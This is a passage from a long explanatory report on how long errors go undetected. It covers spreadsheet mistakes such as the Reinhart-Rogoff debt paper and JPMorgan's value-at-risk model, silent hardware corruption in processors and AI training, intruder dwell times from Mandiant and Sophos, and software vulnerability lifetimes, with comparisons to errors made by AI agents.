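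Across both steps, the differences outside households add up to fewer than 100 additional infections among the contacts in the study. Each of those people could have infected others, and the count leaves out contacts whom nobody named, such as strangers on a bus, but these omissions seem unlikely to explain an estimate as high as 125,000. Fetzer and Graeber's method does include unnamed contacts, but the epidemic was already growing faster in some regions, and their controls may not have removed all of that effect. Several members of Findlater's team worked for the agency that took over Test and Trace, and that agency had an interest in a low estimate. The delay probably caused some additional infections, but the six-figure estimates seem much less certain than their precision suggests.

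### Growth above 90% debt

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. They reported that growth averaged −0.1% when public debt was above 90% of a country's annual output, and roughly 3–4% at lower levels of debt. George Osborne cited the 90% level in a speech in February 2010, before he became Britain's finance minister that May, and Paul Ryan later cited the research in a budget plan for US House Republicans.

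Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and couldn't. He found the cause only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* in April 2013, more than three years after the first version of the debt paper.

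In 2013, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found that a spreadsheet formula behind Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper "Growth in a Time of Debt" averaged only 15 of the 20 rows it was meant to cover, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. They also objected that the calculation had no data for several high-debt years just after the Second World War in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and that it averaged each country's years and then weighted all countries equally. New Zealand's only remaining high-debt year was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as 19 years of British data.

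The country averages in Herndon, Ash and Pollin's paper show how much each correction matters:

| Corrections, each added to the ones above | Average growth when debt exceeds 90% |
|---|---|
| None, as published | −0.1% |
| Include all 20 rows | About 0.3% |
| Include the missing postwar years | 1.9% |
| Give every year equal weight | 2.2% |

The spreadsheet error therefore explains only 0.3 or 0.4 points of the 2.3-point difference. The split of the rest between the two disputed choices depends on the order in which the corrections are made. Weighting every year equally would by itself raise the published figure to about 1.7%, because New Zealand's bad year would then make up 1/71 of the average instead of 1/7.

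Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong and issued a correction in May 2013. They denied leaving out years selectively, and said the missing data had not been ready when they wrote the paper. They defended weighting countries equally as a way to stop one long episode from dominating the average. They pointed out that their paper had reported medians, which showed growth only about one percentage point lower when debt was above 90% of GDP. Herndon, Ash and Pollin found a similar difference, with average growth of 3.2% for debt between 60% and 90% of GDP and 2.2% above that. The corrected figures therefore still showed slower growth at high debt, but no sudden drop. Neither calculation can show whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt.

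By 2013, governments had passed three years of budgets. Those budgets might have been much the same without the paper, since many of the politicians who cited it already wanted to reduce deficits. But if anyone cut spending in 2011 because of the −0.1% figure, the correction came too late to reverse that cut.

### JPMorgan's halved volatility

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London were building very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies fail to pay their debts. The bank monitored these positions partly using value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20.

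The office switched to a new model for this estimate in late January. According to the bank's own investigation, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. To measure how much a rate had changed, one step should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

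The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk, though it couldn't tell how much the value at risk fell or when the error entered the calculation. The US Senate's investigation, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the new model as a whole cut the office's value-at-risk figure from $132 million to $66 million.

Heavy losses led the bank to review the calculation. It abandoned the model on 10 May and found the division error only afterwards. It revised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, but this did not shrink the portfolio, which had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value during the quarter. The positions were so large that the bank couldn't sell them quickly without moving prices against itself, and the losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

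On 23 March, the office's head had ordered the traders to stop. Someone would therefore have had to find the error within about eight weeks of the switch to limit the size of the positions, and much sooner to prevent most of the growth. Even then, finding it might not have helped, because the Senate investigation counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of the year, and managers often responded by raising the limit or disregarding it. The spreadsheet error removed one warning among many and was not the main cause of the loss.

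### How common spreadsheet errors are

Raymond Panko's 2008 review, *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, found that about 88% of the spreadsheets examined in field audits of organisations since 1995 contained at least one error. Press reports in 2024 gave a figure of 94%, which came from a literature review by Pak-Lok Poon and colleagues that summarised earlier research and did not audit new spreadsheets.

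In *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009), Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson reported that 0.8–1.8% of the formulas in 50 working spreadsheets were wrong, depending on what counts as an error. This is compatible with Panko's much higher percentage, because a large spreadsheet has many formulas, any of which could be wrong. If 1% of formulas are wrong and the errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

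Most of those errors may not matter much. When Powell, Baker and Lawson traced the effects of errors in 25 spreadsheets, many of the errors changed no result, and many of the rest affected only unimportant parts. A few had a substantial effect on important figures. But an audit may miss some errors, and the spreadsheets organisations agree to show researchers may not be typical.

Laboratory studies can measure how many errors reviewers miss because the researchers plant the errors themselves. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three and reached 83%, but only by pooling what each member had already found. Three people would have found about 95% together if their misses had been independent, but some errors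 were hard for everyone.

The students were looking for errors in a small spreadsheet. A manager who opens a finished report to read the total will probably find fewer, although experience of the business may help them notice figures that look wrong. Neither kind of study measures detection latency. An audit can show that a formula is wrong today, but usually not how long it has been wrong or how many people have used the result.

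### AI systems that analyse data

An AI system's wrong figure can look like a correct one, and the person who asked for it may never look at the calculation. For example, a model that averages a column without noticing that one entry is 100 times too large still returns an ordinary-looking number. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a common cause of such errors by adding faults to real tables, such as missing values, inconsistent formats, extreme outliers and contradictory entries. Across 2,980 combinations of tables and questions, leading models did reasonably well on clean tables and significantly worse on the faulty ones.

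*DABstep* (2025), by Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, tested AI agents on 450 tasks based on work at the payments company Adyen. Many required an agent to combine transaction data with rules in a manual, for example to calculate a fee. The best agent at the time answered 14.55% of the hard tasks correctly. Newer systems have scored much higher, so this figure is a poor guide to today's error rate.

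Both tests grade the final answer. They measure how often a system is wrong under difficult conditions, but not how many of those errors are silent, with no warning to the user that something might be wrong. A warning would have helped with the missing Covid cases only if someone had read it within days.

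## Silent data corruption in processors and storage

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong value but the program finishes normally and no log records a fault. For example, a correct spreadsheet formula gives a wrong total if the processor miscalculates it. These errors are rare on any one machine, but companies with very large numbers of processors have spent years looking for them, so there is unusually good evidence on how long they stay hidden.

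### How a core gets a calculation wrong

Server memory has extra circuits that detect when a stored bit has changed. Much of the arithmetic circuitry in a processor's cores has no such check, so a manufacturing defect or wear there can change a result without triggering an error report.

The fault often depends on the numbers involved. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a processor at Meta that correctly multiplies 3 by 5 but gets 10 for 3 times 4. Other faults appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds, or with age. In one experiment, Meta's engineers repeated the same calculations on a device every day for six months before it failed.

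Temperature can also affect whether a faulty processor makes errors. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined 27 faulty processors from Alibaba's cloud service in detail. One failed a particular test only above 59°C, which is within the normal working range, and days of testing below that temperature did not reproduce the error. On another, one core made errors only while the other cores were busy, because they shared its cooling. On a third, errors became less frequent after an update to the test software, because the new version was more efficient and produced less heat.

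Corrupted values can look plausible. Among the errors Wang and colleagues recorded in double-precision numbers, the format most spreadsheets use, 99.9% changed the result by less than 0.02%. A check that rejects only implausible results would miss nearly all of these errors. The errors in 32-bit integers, which store whole numbers, were often much larger, and about 40% of them exceeded the correct value.

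### Files of size zero

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traces missing files to a fault in a single processor core. Meta compresses files that nobody is reading and decompresses them on request. Before decompressing a file, the software calculates its size and skips the file if the size is zero. On one machine, this calculation sometimes returned zero for files that had contents, so the software never wrote them to the output database. Zero is a valid size, so nothing reported an error until an application looked for the files and couldn't find them.

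The engineers began with a job that ran on many machines and failed only occasionally. They reproduced the failure on one machine, then made the program run in a single sequence instead of several at once. It then failed consistently for certain values on core 59. The core returned 0 for 1.1 to the power of 53, which is about 156.24. For 1.1 to the power of 52, it returned 142, which is correct after rounding down. Some of its wrong answers were less conspicuous than zero, such as 32,809 for 1.1 to the power of 107 instead of 26,854.

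Meta warns that such a fault can take months to debug. Once the engineers had a calculation that reliably failed, they added it to their regular tests and found more machines that computed it incorrectly.

### How many processors are faulty

In 2021 Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Rama Govindaraju and other Google engineers reported a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines.

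Wang and colleagues gave a more exact figure of 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000. They ran 633 tests on more than a million Alibaba processors over 32 months, and the manufacturer confirmed the faulty ones. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine chip designs, and it was no lower in newer designs than in older ones.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimated that Google's fleet has about 10 defective chips per 10,000, almost three times Alibaba's rate. The Google estimate starts from chips that engineers had replaced for any sign of a defect, including crashes, whereas Alibaba's relies mostly on the company's tests. Both are probably too low, since no set of tests can cover every input and condition.

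### How long a faulty processor stays in use

Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service, but Mitra and colleagues found that a few days of testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines on one widely used Google platform. Tests during service caught another 29%, monitoring for suspicious events caught 49%, and checks that programmers had built into important services caught the last 10%.

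The two companies counted different things. Alibaba's total leaves out most faults that its tests cannot detect, and those might be the ones that surface late. If Google had counted only the machines that failed a test, its early share would be 30%. Alibaba tested at three points before service, while Google's 12% covers only one. Google's figure also includes chips that crash instead of returning wrong answers.

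Once a processor is in service, detection latency depends on how often someone tests it. Dixit and colleagues compared Meta's two testing methods over about three years. Fleetscanner tests a machine when engineers have already taken it out of service for an upgrade or repair. Ripple runs very short tests alongside live work. The table covers most of the faults that at least one of these methods found in one family of processor defects.

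| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a test | About 1 minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Known faults it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Known faults that only it can find | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Ripple finds most faults much faster than Fleetscanner, but it cannot replace Fleetscanner's maintenance tests. Nearly a quarter of the known faults appeared only in those longer tests, so they could still go undetected for half a year. Only Ripple found another 7%, which appear when a processor switches rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work. A long uninterrupted test does not reproduce that switching. These proportions differ for other kinds of defect.

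Suppose Fleetscanner tests a machine in January and one of its cores starts to fail in February. The core could produce wrong results until July. If the company keeps backups for 35 days, the longest automatic setting on Amazon's RDS, every remaining backup would date from after the fault began. Meta (2025) has since shortened the Fleetscanner cycle to 45–60 days and Ripple's to days, but even 45 days is longer than the 35-day backup period. Alibaba tests every three months.

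Meta has also added Hardware Sentinel, which analyses the errors that ordinary programs raise instead of running tests. It looks for errors concentrated on a single core. Meta says it outperforms testing by 41% but doesn't explain what the percentage measures. Hardware Sentinel would presumably miss a core that returns wrong values without ever causing a program to fail.

#### Tests that miss the fault

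Scheduled tests can miss a fault, and some of Alibaba's faulty processors had passed several rounds of them. How often a faulty chip produces errors depends greatly on its workload. When Wang and colleagues repeated tests that a processor had already failed, about half of the combinations of processor and test produced more than one error a minute. Mitra and colleagues ran a large number of tests on chips they knew to be faulty and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one for every 51 days of testing. They call this frequent, which it is compared with errors caused by radiation. But if errors arrived evenly at that rate, a ten-hour round of tests would have less than a 1% chance of detecting the fault.

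Better-chosen tests can find more faults in less time. In one group of tens of thousands of Alibaba processors, 560 of the 633 tests never found anything. Wang and colleagues built a system called Farron that gives more time to tests that have found faults before and limits the processor's temperature between rounds. It cut the average test round from 10.55 hours to 1.02 and found a larger share of the known errors. But they evaluated it on six processors already known to be faulty, so it may do less well against an unfamiliar defect. In *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, two of the researchers, Wang and Zhang, still describe existing defences as inefficient.

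### Why checksums miss a wrong calculation

Disks also corrupt data silently, but checksums catch most of it. The system stores a checksum with each file when writing it, and a mismatch during a later read or scrub shows that something has changed since.

The best-known field rates for storage corruption come from *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (2008). Lakshmi Bairavasundaram and colleagues followed 1.53 million disks over 41 months and counted more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. Within 17 months, 0.66% of the cheaper disks and 0.06% of the more expensive ones had at least one mismatch. The storage systems detected 8% of the mismatches while rebuilding a failed disk, when the data needed to repair them might already have been lost. The disks date from the 2000s, so these rates are a poor guide to current disks and solid-state drives.

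The checksums exposed those errors because the system had calculated them while the data was still correct. But a defective core can produce a wrong value before the system calculates the checksum. If the core computes an invoice total as €3,410 instead of €3,490, the checksum will be for €3,410, and every later check will confirm that the file still contains €3,410.

A defective core can also miscalculate the checksum itself. One Alibaba service falsely reported invalid data 26 times in about four and a half hours because of a single faulty processor. False alarms at least alert engineers to a problem. Wang and colleagues consider erasure coding more dangerous, which rebuilds a lost block of data from other blocks. If one of those is wrong, the rebuilt block will be wrong too.

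Running each calculation on two processors and comparing the results would catch many of these errors, but it roughly doubles the computing needed. Wang and colleagues think that is worthwhile only for a small number of critical applications.

### Corruption in AI training

Training a large AI model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips. At each step, the chips compute gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's parameters, and then combine those gradients. A wrong gradient from one chip can therefore affect the whole model within one step.

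Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). Meta had a similar rate when it trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Of the 419 unplanned interruptions that Lockwood lists in *silent data corruption*, six (1.4%) were cases of silent corruption, or one every nine days over 54 days of training. The list includes only errors that someone noticed, so the true number may be higher.

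Some faults are easy to notice, such as those that produce a NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Calculations that use a NaN generally return another one, so it spreads through the cluster and can halt the run. Other faults leave the gradient wrong but within the normal range. Meta reports that training then appears to progress without the model improving, and that the effects can take weeks or months to observe. *TrainSDC* points out that the immediate size of an error does not reliably predict the damage, because some large errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates.

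Checking only a sample of the work delays detection. Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. Among chips known to be defective, the median rate was one wrong output per 45 days of checked time. A chip with that error rate would make about eight errors in a year of continuous use, and checking 1% of its running time would catch one roughly every 12 years.

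#### Finding the faulty chip

When engineers suspect corruption, they can return to a checkpoint and repeat the calculation. Google made its training deterministic, so the same steps on the same data should give exactly the same result. If a NaN appears the first time but not the second, the hardware was probably at fault. A chip that makes the same mistake every time would pass this comparison, so the repeat also needs to run on different chips. One of Meta's methods does this at random points during training and halts the run if the two results differ.

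Meta searches for the chip causing the error by running short training tests on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster. If each test halved the number of possible chips, finding one among 16,000 would take 14 rounds. The search works only if the error recurs each time the chip is tested, but changes in data, voltage or temperature can make it disappear.

#### How far training goes back

The amount of work lost depends mostly on how soon the error is detected. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a prototype that checks individual matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models. The prototype locates the wrong value, then corrects it or repeats that part of the calculation, so the run doesn't have to return to a checkpoint. It works on whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences that could be mistaken for errors.

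*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes checking each update to the model. In experiments with deliberately introduced faults, repeating only the most recent training step limited the damage from the harmful updates that the check detected. Artificial faults may be easier to handle than real ones, which usually appear only under certain conditions or after long use. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) was the first detailed public study to train models on machines that had failed a cloud company's own tests.

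If nobody catches the error at the step where it happens, engineers have to remove the faulty machine and restart from a saved checkpoint. After weeks of slightly wrong gradients, the recent checkpoints also contain the damage, and Meta warns that restarts become ineffective. Meta sometimes saves checkpoints more often to isolate a faulty machine faster. This helps after a NaN, but unless Meta also keeps more checkpoints, they cover a shorter period and slow corruption becomes harder to undo.

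Rollback is less useful once a finished model is answering questions. A faulty chip can give wrong results to thousands of people, and replacing the chip does not help anyone who has already acted on those results.

### Comparison with agents' errors

The agent that rounded prices in the parts catalogue failed in much the same way as core 59. It handled most records correctly, and its wrong prices were plausible and in a valid format. A spot check could easily have missed them, just as testing the core with 1.1 to the power of 52 would have missed its fault.

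A suspect core is easier to investigate than a suspect agent, though. Engineers know what 1.1 to the power of 53 should be, so they can repeat the calculation under different conditions until the core fails, then move its work to a healthy processor. An agent's task often has no known answer to compare with. Two attempts may differ and both be acceptable, and a second copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistake. Someone who suspects the catalogue agent therefore has to compare its prices with an independent record, such as the supplier's contract.

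## How long intruders go unnoticed

An intruder in a company's network, like a faulty processor, can go unnoticed for months. Few organisations publish figures on how long bad edits stay hidden, but security companies have published figures for intrusions for more than a decade. The best-known come from Mandiant's annual *M-Trends* reports, which began in 2010.

### What Mandiant counts

Dwell time is an intrusion's detection latency, L, and Mandiant publishes the median across the cases it investigates each year. An intrusion can be detected when the victim's staff notice something, an outside organisation warns them, or the attacker sends a ransom note. Investigators estimate the start date from the evidence that remains, so the measured dwell time is probably too short if the earliest traces have disappeared.

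The figures come from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. They therefore include an intrusion only if someone discovers it and Mandiant investigates. They leave out companies that never notice an infection or that remove it themselves.

SecurityWeek (2026) gives the medians for 2015 and for 2023 to 2025. Most of the other medians come from SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact*, and the 2022 median comes from ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023).

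| Year | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 205 days |
| 2015 | 146 days |
| 2018 | 78 days |
| 2019 | 56 days |
| 2020 | 24 days |
| 2021 (15 months from October 2020) | 21 days |
| 2022 | 16 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get remote jobs and earn money for their government. Both kinds of intruder went unnoticed for a median of 122 days in 2025. Some of the workers went undetected for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

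### Ransomware ends its own dwell time

Part of the fall in detection time since 2015 is due to ransomware rather than better detection, because ransomware groups have to announce themselves to get paid, while spies try to stay hidden. In 2021 the median ransomware intrusion went unnoticed for nine days in the Asia-Pacific region and four days elsewhere.

Suppose investigators handle five intrusions, with dwell times of 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 days. The median is 30 days. If they also handle two ransomware attacks that lasted four days each, the median falls to 10 days, even though nobody found any of the original five sooner.

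Something similar seems to have happened in 2021, when the overall median fell from 24 days to 21 but the median for intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 12 to 18. The improvement came from intrusions that victims learned about from someone else, for which the median fell from 73 days to 28. SecurityWeek points out that these included cases in which the victim learned from a ransom note.

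Ransomware cannot easily explain the whole decline, though. In a press release carried by Medianet (2024), Mandiant suggests that the median fell from 16 days to 10 in 2023 probably because ransomware's share of cases rose from 18% to 23%. But even if every ransomware attack in both years was discovered within 16 days, that change alone would have raised the share of all intrusions discovered within 16 days from 50% to only 53%. A median of 10 days means that half were discovered within 10 days. Defenders may also have become faster, attackers may have moved faster, or Mandiant may have had different clients.

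Over the full period, ransomware could account for more of the fall. Suppose that none of the 2015 cases involved ransomware and that dwell times followed a lognormal curve with the spread used earlier for agents' errors. If short ransomware attacks then grew to 23% of cases and nothing else changed, the median would fall from 146 days to about 68, still far above 10. In 2025, ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations, which may explain some of the rise in the median to 14 days.

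### Who discovers the intrusion

Victims usually learn of an intruder sooner when they find it themselves than when an outside organisation tells them. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reports that the median time an intruder went unnoticed in 2024 was 10 days when the victim found the intrusion, 26 when an outside organisation reported it, and 5 when the attacker did.

Help Net Security reports that in 2025 intruders went unnoticed for about 9 days when victims discovered them and 25 days when outsiders notified the victim. For outside notification in 2024, it gives 11 days, but Kutscher gives 26. The 11 may include cases revealed by ransom notes, so it is unclear whether outside notification became slower or hardly changed. Victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. Outside organisations notified victims of another 34%, and attackers revealed the remaining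 14%.

These medians don't show how much sooner a company would find intrusions if it looked harder. An intrusion that its staff found in a week may have been easier to detect than one that only an outsider noticed.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days across 661 of the company's own cases from November 2024 to October 2025. This is much lower than Mandiant's 14 days, but the two companies have different clients. In the Sophos data, 84% of the organisations have fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% of the cases come from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. The median was two days for those customers and five for organisations that called in Sophos' incident-response team.

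The previous year's report, Sophos' *It takes two* (2025), separates ransomware from other attacks:

| Median dwell time in 2024 | Ransomware | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Called in Sophos for the incident | 4 days | 11.5 days |
| Already monitored by Sophos | 3 days | 1 day |

Monitoring makes little difference to how long ransomware attacks go unnoticed, probably because the attacker decides when the attack becomes visible. The difference is large for other attacks, but Sophos sells monitoring, and the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. An organisation without monitoring may call for help only after something serious has happened, while a monitoring team also records brief intrusions that might have come to nothing.

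### What a 14-day median leaves out

A median dwell time of 14 days doesn't show how many intrusions outlast backups that are kept for 30 days. Cybernexum's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) reports that 45.1% of the 2024 cases were discovered within a week, but the long cases matter more for backups. In 2021, 20% of Mandiant's investigations involved dwell times of between 90 and 300 days. Another 8% involved more than a year and a half, and half of those exceeded 700 days. At least 28% of the intrusions therefore went unnoticed for more than 30 days, and since the median was 21 days, the share was no higher than 50%. In all those cases, a company with 30 days of backups would have had no copy from before the break-in.

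The same figures provide a rough test of the two curves used earlier for agents' errors. With the median set to 21 days, the curves compare with Mandiant's cases as follows:

| Dwell time | Mandiant's cases, 2021 | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90 days | At least 28% | 5% | 23% |
| More than a year and a half | 8% | About 1 in 70 million | 5% |

The exponential curve is badly wrong about long intrusions. The lognormal curve is much closer, although it still predicts too few of them.

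At least half of the espionage and North Korean IT worker cases went unnoticed for 122 days or more, so 30-day backups do not adequately protect against them. Even the 90-day maximum that some cloud services allow would be too short for those cases.

Some harm happens long before any backup expires. In the latest Sophos figures, attackers who stole data typically did so a little over three days into the attack, and less than two hours before anyone detected them. *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) reports that Mandiant's own teams, which attack clients' networks as a test, need five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. Detecting an intruder on day 14 can still leave time to restore altered files, but restoring them does not undo the theft of secrets.

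### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

Long intrusions can also outlast the records that investigators need. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continued access to a system. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in a campaign to spy on American law firms, technology companies and other businesses. The paper attributes the campaign to UNC5221 and closely related groups, all with suspected links to China.

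The intruders installed BRICKSTORM on network appliances and the systems that manage virtual machines, where ordinary security software often cannot run. They went undetected for a mean of 393 days, which isn't directly comparable with the 14-day median because a few very long cases can raise a mean.

Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. If a victim discovers an intrusion after 393 days, those logs cover only the last 23% of it. In many of the cases, evidence of the original break-in was gone by the time Mandiant investigated. Victims who don't know how the intruders got in can't be sure they have shut them out, and without a starting date it is hard to tell which backups are clean. Mandiant adds that victims who can't establish what the intruders stole may have to assume the worst and disclose it.

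The intruders also removed evidence themselves. In one case they created an account, used it to install the BRICKSTORM backdoor, and deleted the account soon after. In several others they had removed the backdoor by the time investigators arrived, and only old backup images still contained it. A backup that is unsafe to restore can therefore still help establish when an intruder was present. Yoder and colleagues recommend scanning stored backups for the backdoor, and several Mandiant customers have found it that way.

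Finding the backdoor did not always end the intrusion. After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a new copy of the backdoor, set not to contact them until a date months later. If the victim had checked for suspicious traffic for only a few weeks, it might have concluded that the intruders had gone.

Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days. Mandiant's minimum for administrative logs from network devices is a year, which is four weeks shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Many logs are kept for much less time. Sophos found firewalls that kept them for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours, so even a 14-day intrusion would outlast those logs.

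### How far the comparison with agents goes

Intruders try to hide, and Sophos reports that attackers had cleared logs in about 17% of its 2024 cases. Most errors by AI agents involve no attempt to hide, except when an agent breaks into an outside system and behaves like any other intruder. The agent that rounded prices in the parts catalogue used its normal account, and a log of its changes would show every edit. Anyone who suspected a problem could find the wrong prices far more easily than Mandiant's investigators could find BRICKSTORM.

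But someone has to suspect a problem first. Large companies pay people to look for intruders, and many have software that raises an alarm when an account behaves strangely. Often nobody has the job of looking for wrong prices, and an authorised agent editing the catalogue doesn't look strange. Outsiders are also less likely to report the problem. Customers may complain when an invoice is too high, but one who paid €3,000 instead of €3,490 has little reason to mention it.

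These differences have opposite effects, so the 14-day figure can't be used to estimate how long agents' errors stay hidden. The effect of ransomware on the median is more relevant, because people notice a deleted database quickly, just as they notice a ransom note. If a company's agents began deleting more databases, the median latency in its error log would fall, even if wrong prices took as long to find as before. The company would need to track the two kinds of error separately to see whether its checks had improved.

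Both records also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Suppose 100 intrusions take place and victims eventually discover 80 of them, 40 within 14 days. The published median would be 14 days, but only 40% of all the intrusions would have been discovered that quickly.

This problem is probably worse for agents because most companies haven't used them for long. A company that introduced an agent six months ago cannot yet have logged an error that took a year to find, however many such errors the agent has made. Mandiant could find dwell times of more than 700 days in 2021 only because it was investigating networks that intruders had entered about two years earlier.

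## Bugs and vulnerabilities found after AI-written code is merged

Version control keeps every committed version of a program indefinitely. If an agent's change turns out to be wrong after three years, a programmer can still restore the old lines, although later changes may conflict with them. The time limit for undoing what the program did in the meantime can be much shorter.

Suppose an agent updates a shop's ordering software and introduces two flaws. The new version drops the last digit of some phone numbers, and it lets customers see each other's orders by changing a number in the web address. After 60 days a programmer notices both flaws and reverts the change in ten minutes. The software then saves whole phone numbers again, but it never stored the digits it dropped during those 60 days, so no backup contains them. Anyone who copied other people's orders still has them. If the shop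 also distributes the software as an app, customers keep running the faulty version until they update it.

### How long flaws last in code written by people

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit. Researchers usually measure its lifetime by starting from the fix and working back to the commit that introduced the flaw. Git can show which commit last changed each line, so researchers can identify likely commits from the lines that the fix removes and those next to the lines it adds. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues averaged the dates of those commits, giving more weight to commits that accounted for more of the lines. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were known. Estimates for single flaws were often off by a year or more, but the average estimate was only 117 days too long.

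In a study of 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium, vulnerabilities lasted 1,501 days on average, with a median of 1,078. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in the network tool Tcpdump. Each lifetime ends when the project's code is fixed, so it excludes the time users take to install the fix.

Unlike Mandiant's dwell times, the vulnerabilities' lifetimes closely follow an exponential curve up to about 5,000 days. On that curve, projects fix 22% of vulnerabilities within a year and only 2% within 30 days, so almost all of them would outlast backups kept for 30 days.

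The result depends heavily on the method. Li and Paxson's earlier study used the most recent of the likely commits, which gives a minimum lifetime. According to *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), the median of that study's project medians was 438 days. The equivalent figure from Alexopoulos and colleagues' data is 1,554 days, although the two studies also covered different projects. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that half of the vulnerabilities it examined stayed unfixed for more than a year.

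Ordinary bugs don't seem to last as long. Qu (2026) analysed 125,183 Linux kernel bugs in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, using a tag in which developers name the commit that caused the bug they are fixing. The average lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. The analysis appeared on an investment firm's blog without peer review, and only about 28% of the kernel's fixes have the tag.

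One of the bugs, a slow memory leak, lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. A developer introduced it while fixing a different bug. Reproducing it required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

### Why bugs in recent code seem short-lived

Suppose ten flaws entered a project eight months ago, and people will eventually find them after 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 12, 18, 24, 36 and 36 months. Their average lifetime is 14.4 months. So far people have found only the first five, which lasted 3.6 months on average. The other five are right-censored, meaning that their lifetimes are longer than the eight months observed so far.

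If vulnerability lifetimes follow the exponential curve from Alexopoulos and colleagues, people would by now have found only 15% of the vulnerabilities in code merged eight months ago. Those would have lasted 118 days on average, so measuring only them would make an average lifetime of four years look like four months. Agents began contributing to open-source projects in large numbers only in 2025, so no study can yet have observed a three-year lifetime in most of their code.

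Survival analysis, a statistical method from medicine, deals with this by counting each unfinished case as "at least eight months" instead of leaving it out. In the example, it would correctly show that half of the flaws lasted seven months or less. But the method requires the number of unfinished cases, which researchers can count for lines that nobody has changed yet but not for bugs that nobody has found.

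Gaps in old records can cause the opposite error. In Qu's data, kernel bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, compared with 0.8 years for those introduced in 2022. Qu notes that the 2022 figure is censored and prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. But LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* shows no tagged fixes in any version up to 2.6.37, released in January 2011. Qu's data therefore omits bugs that were both introduced and fixed in 2010, which makes the 2010 share too low and the 2010 average too high.

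### Comparing AI-written and human-written code

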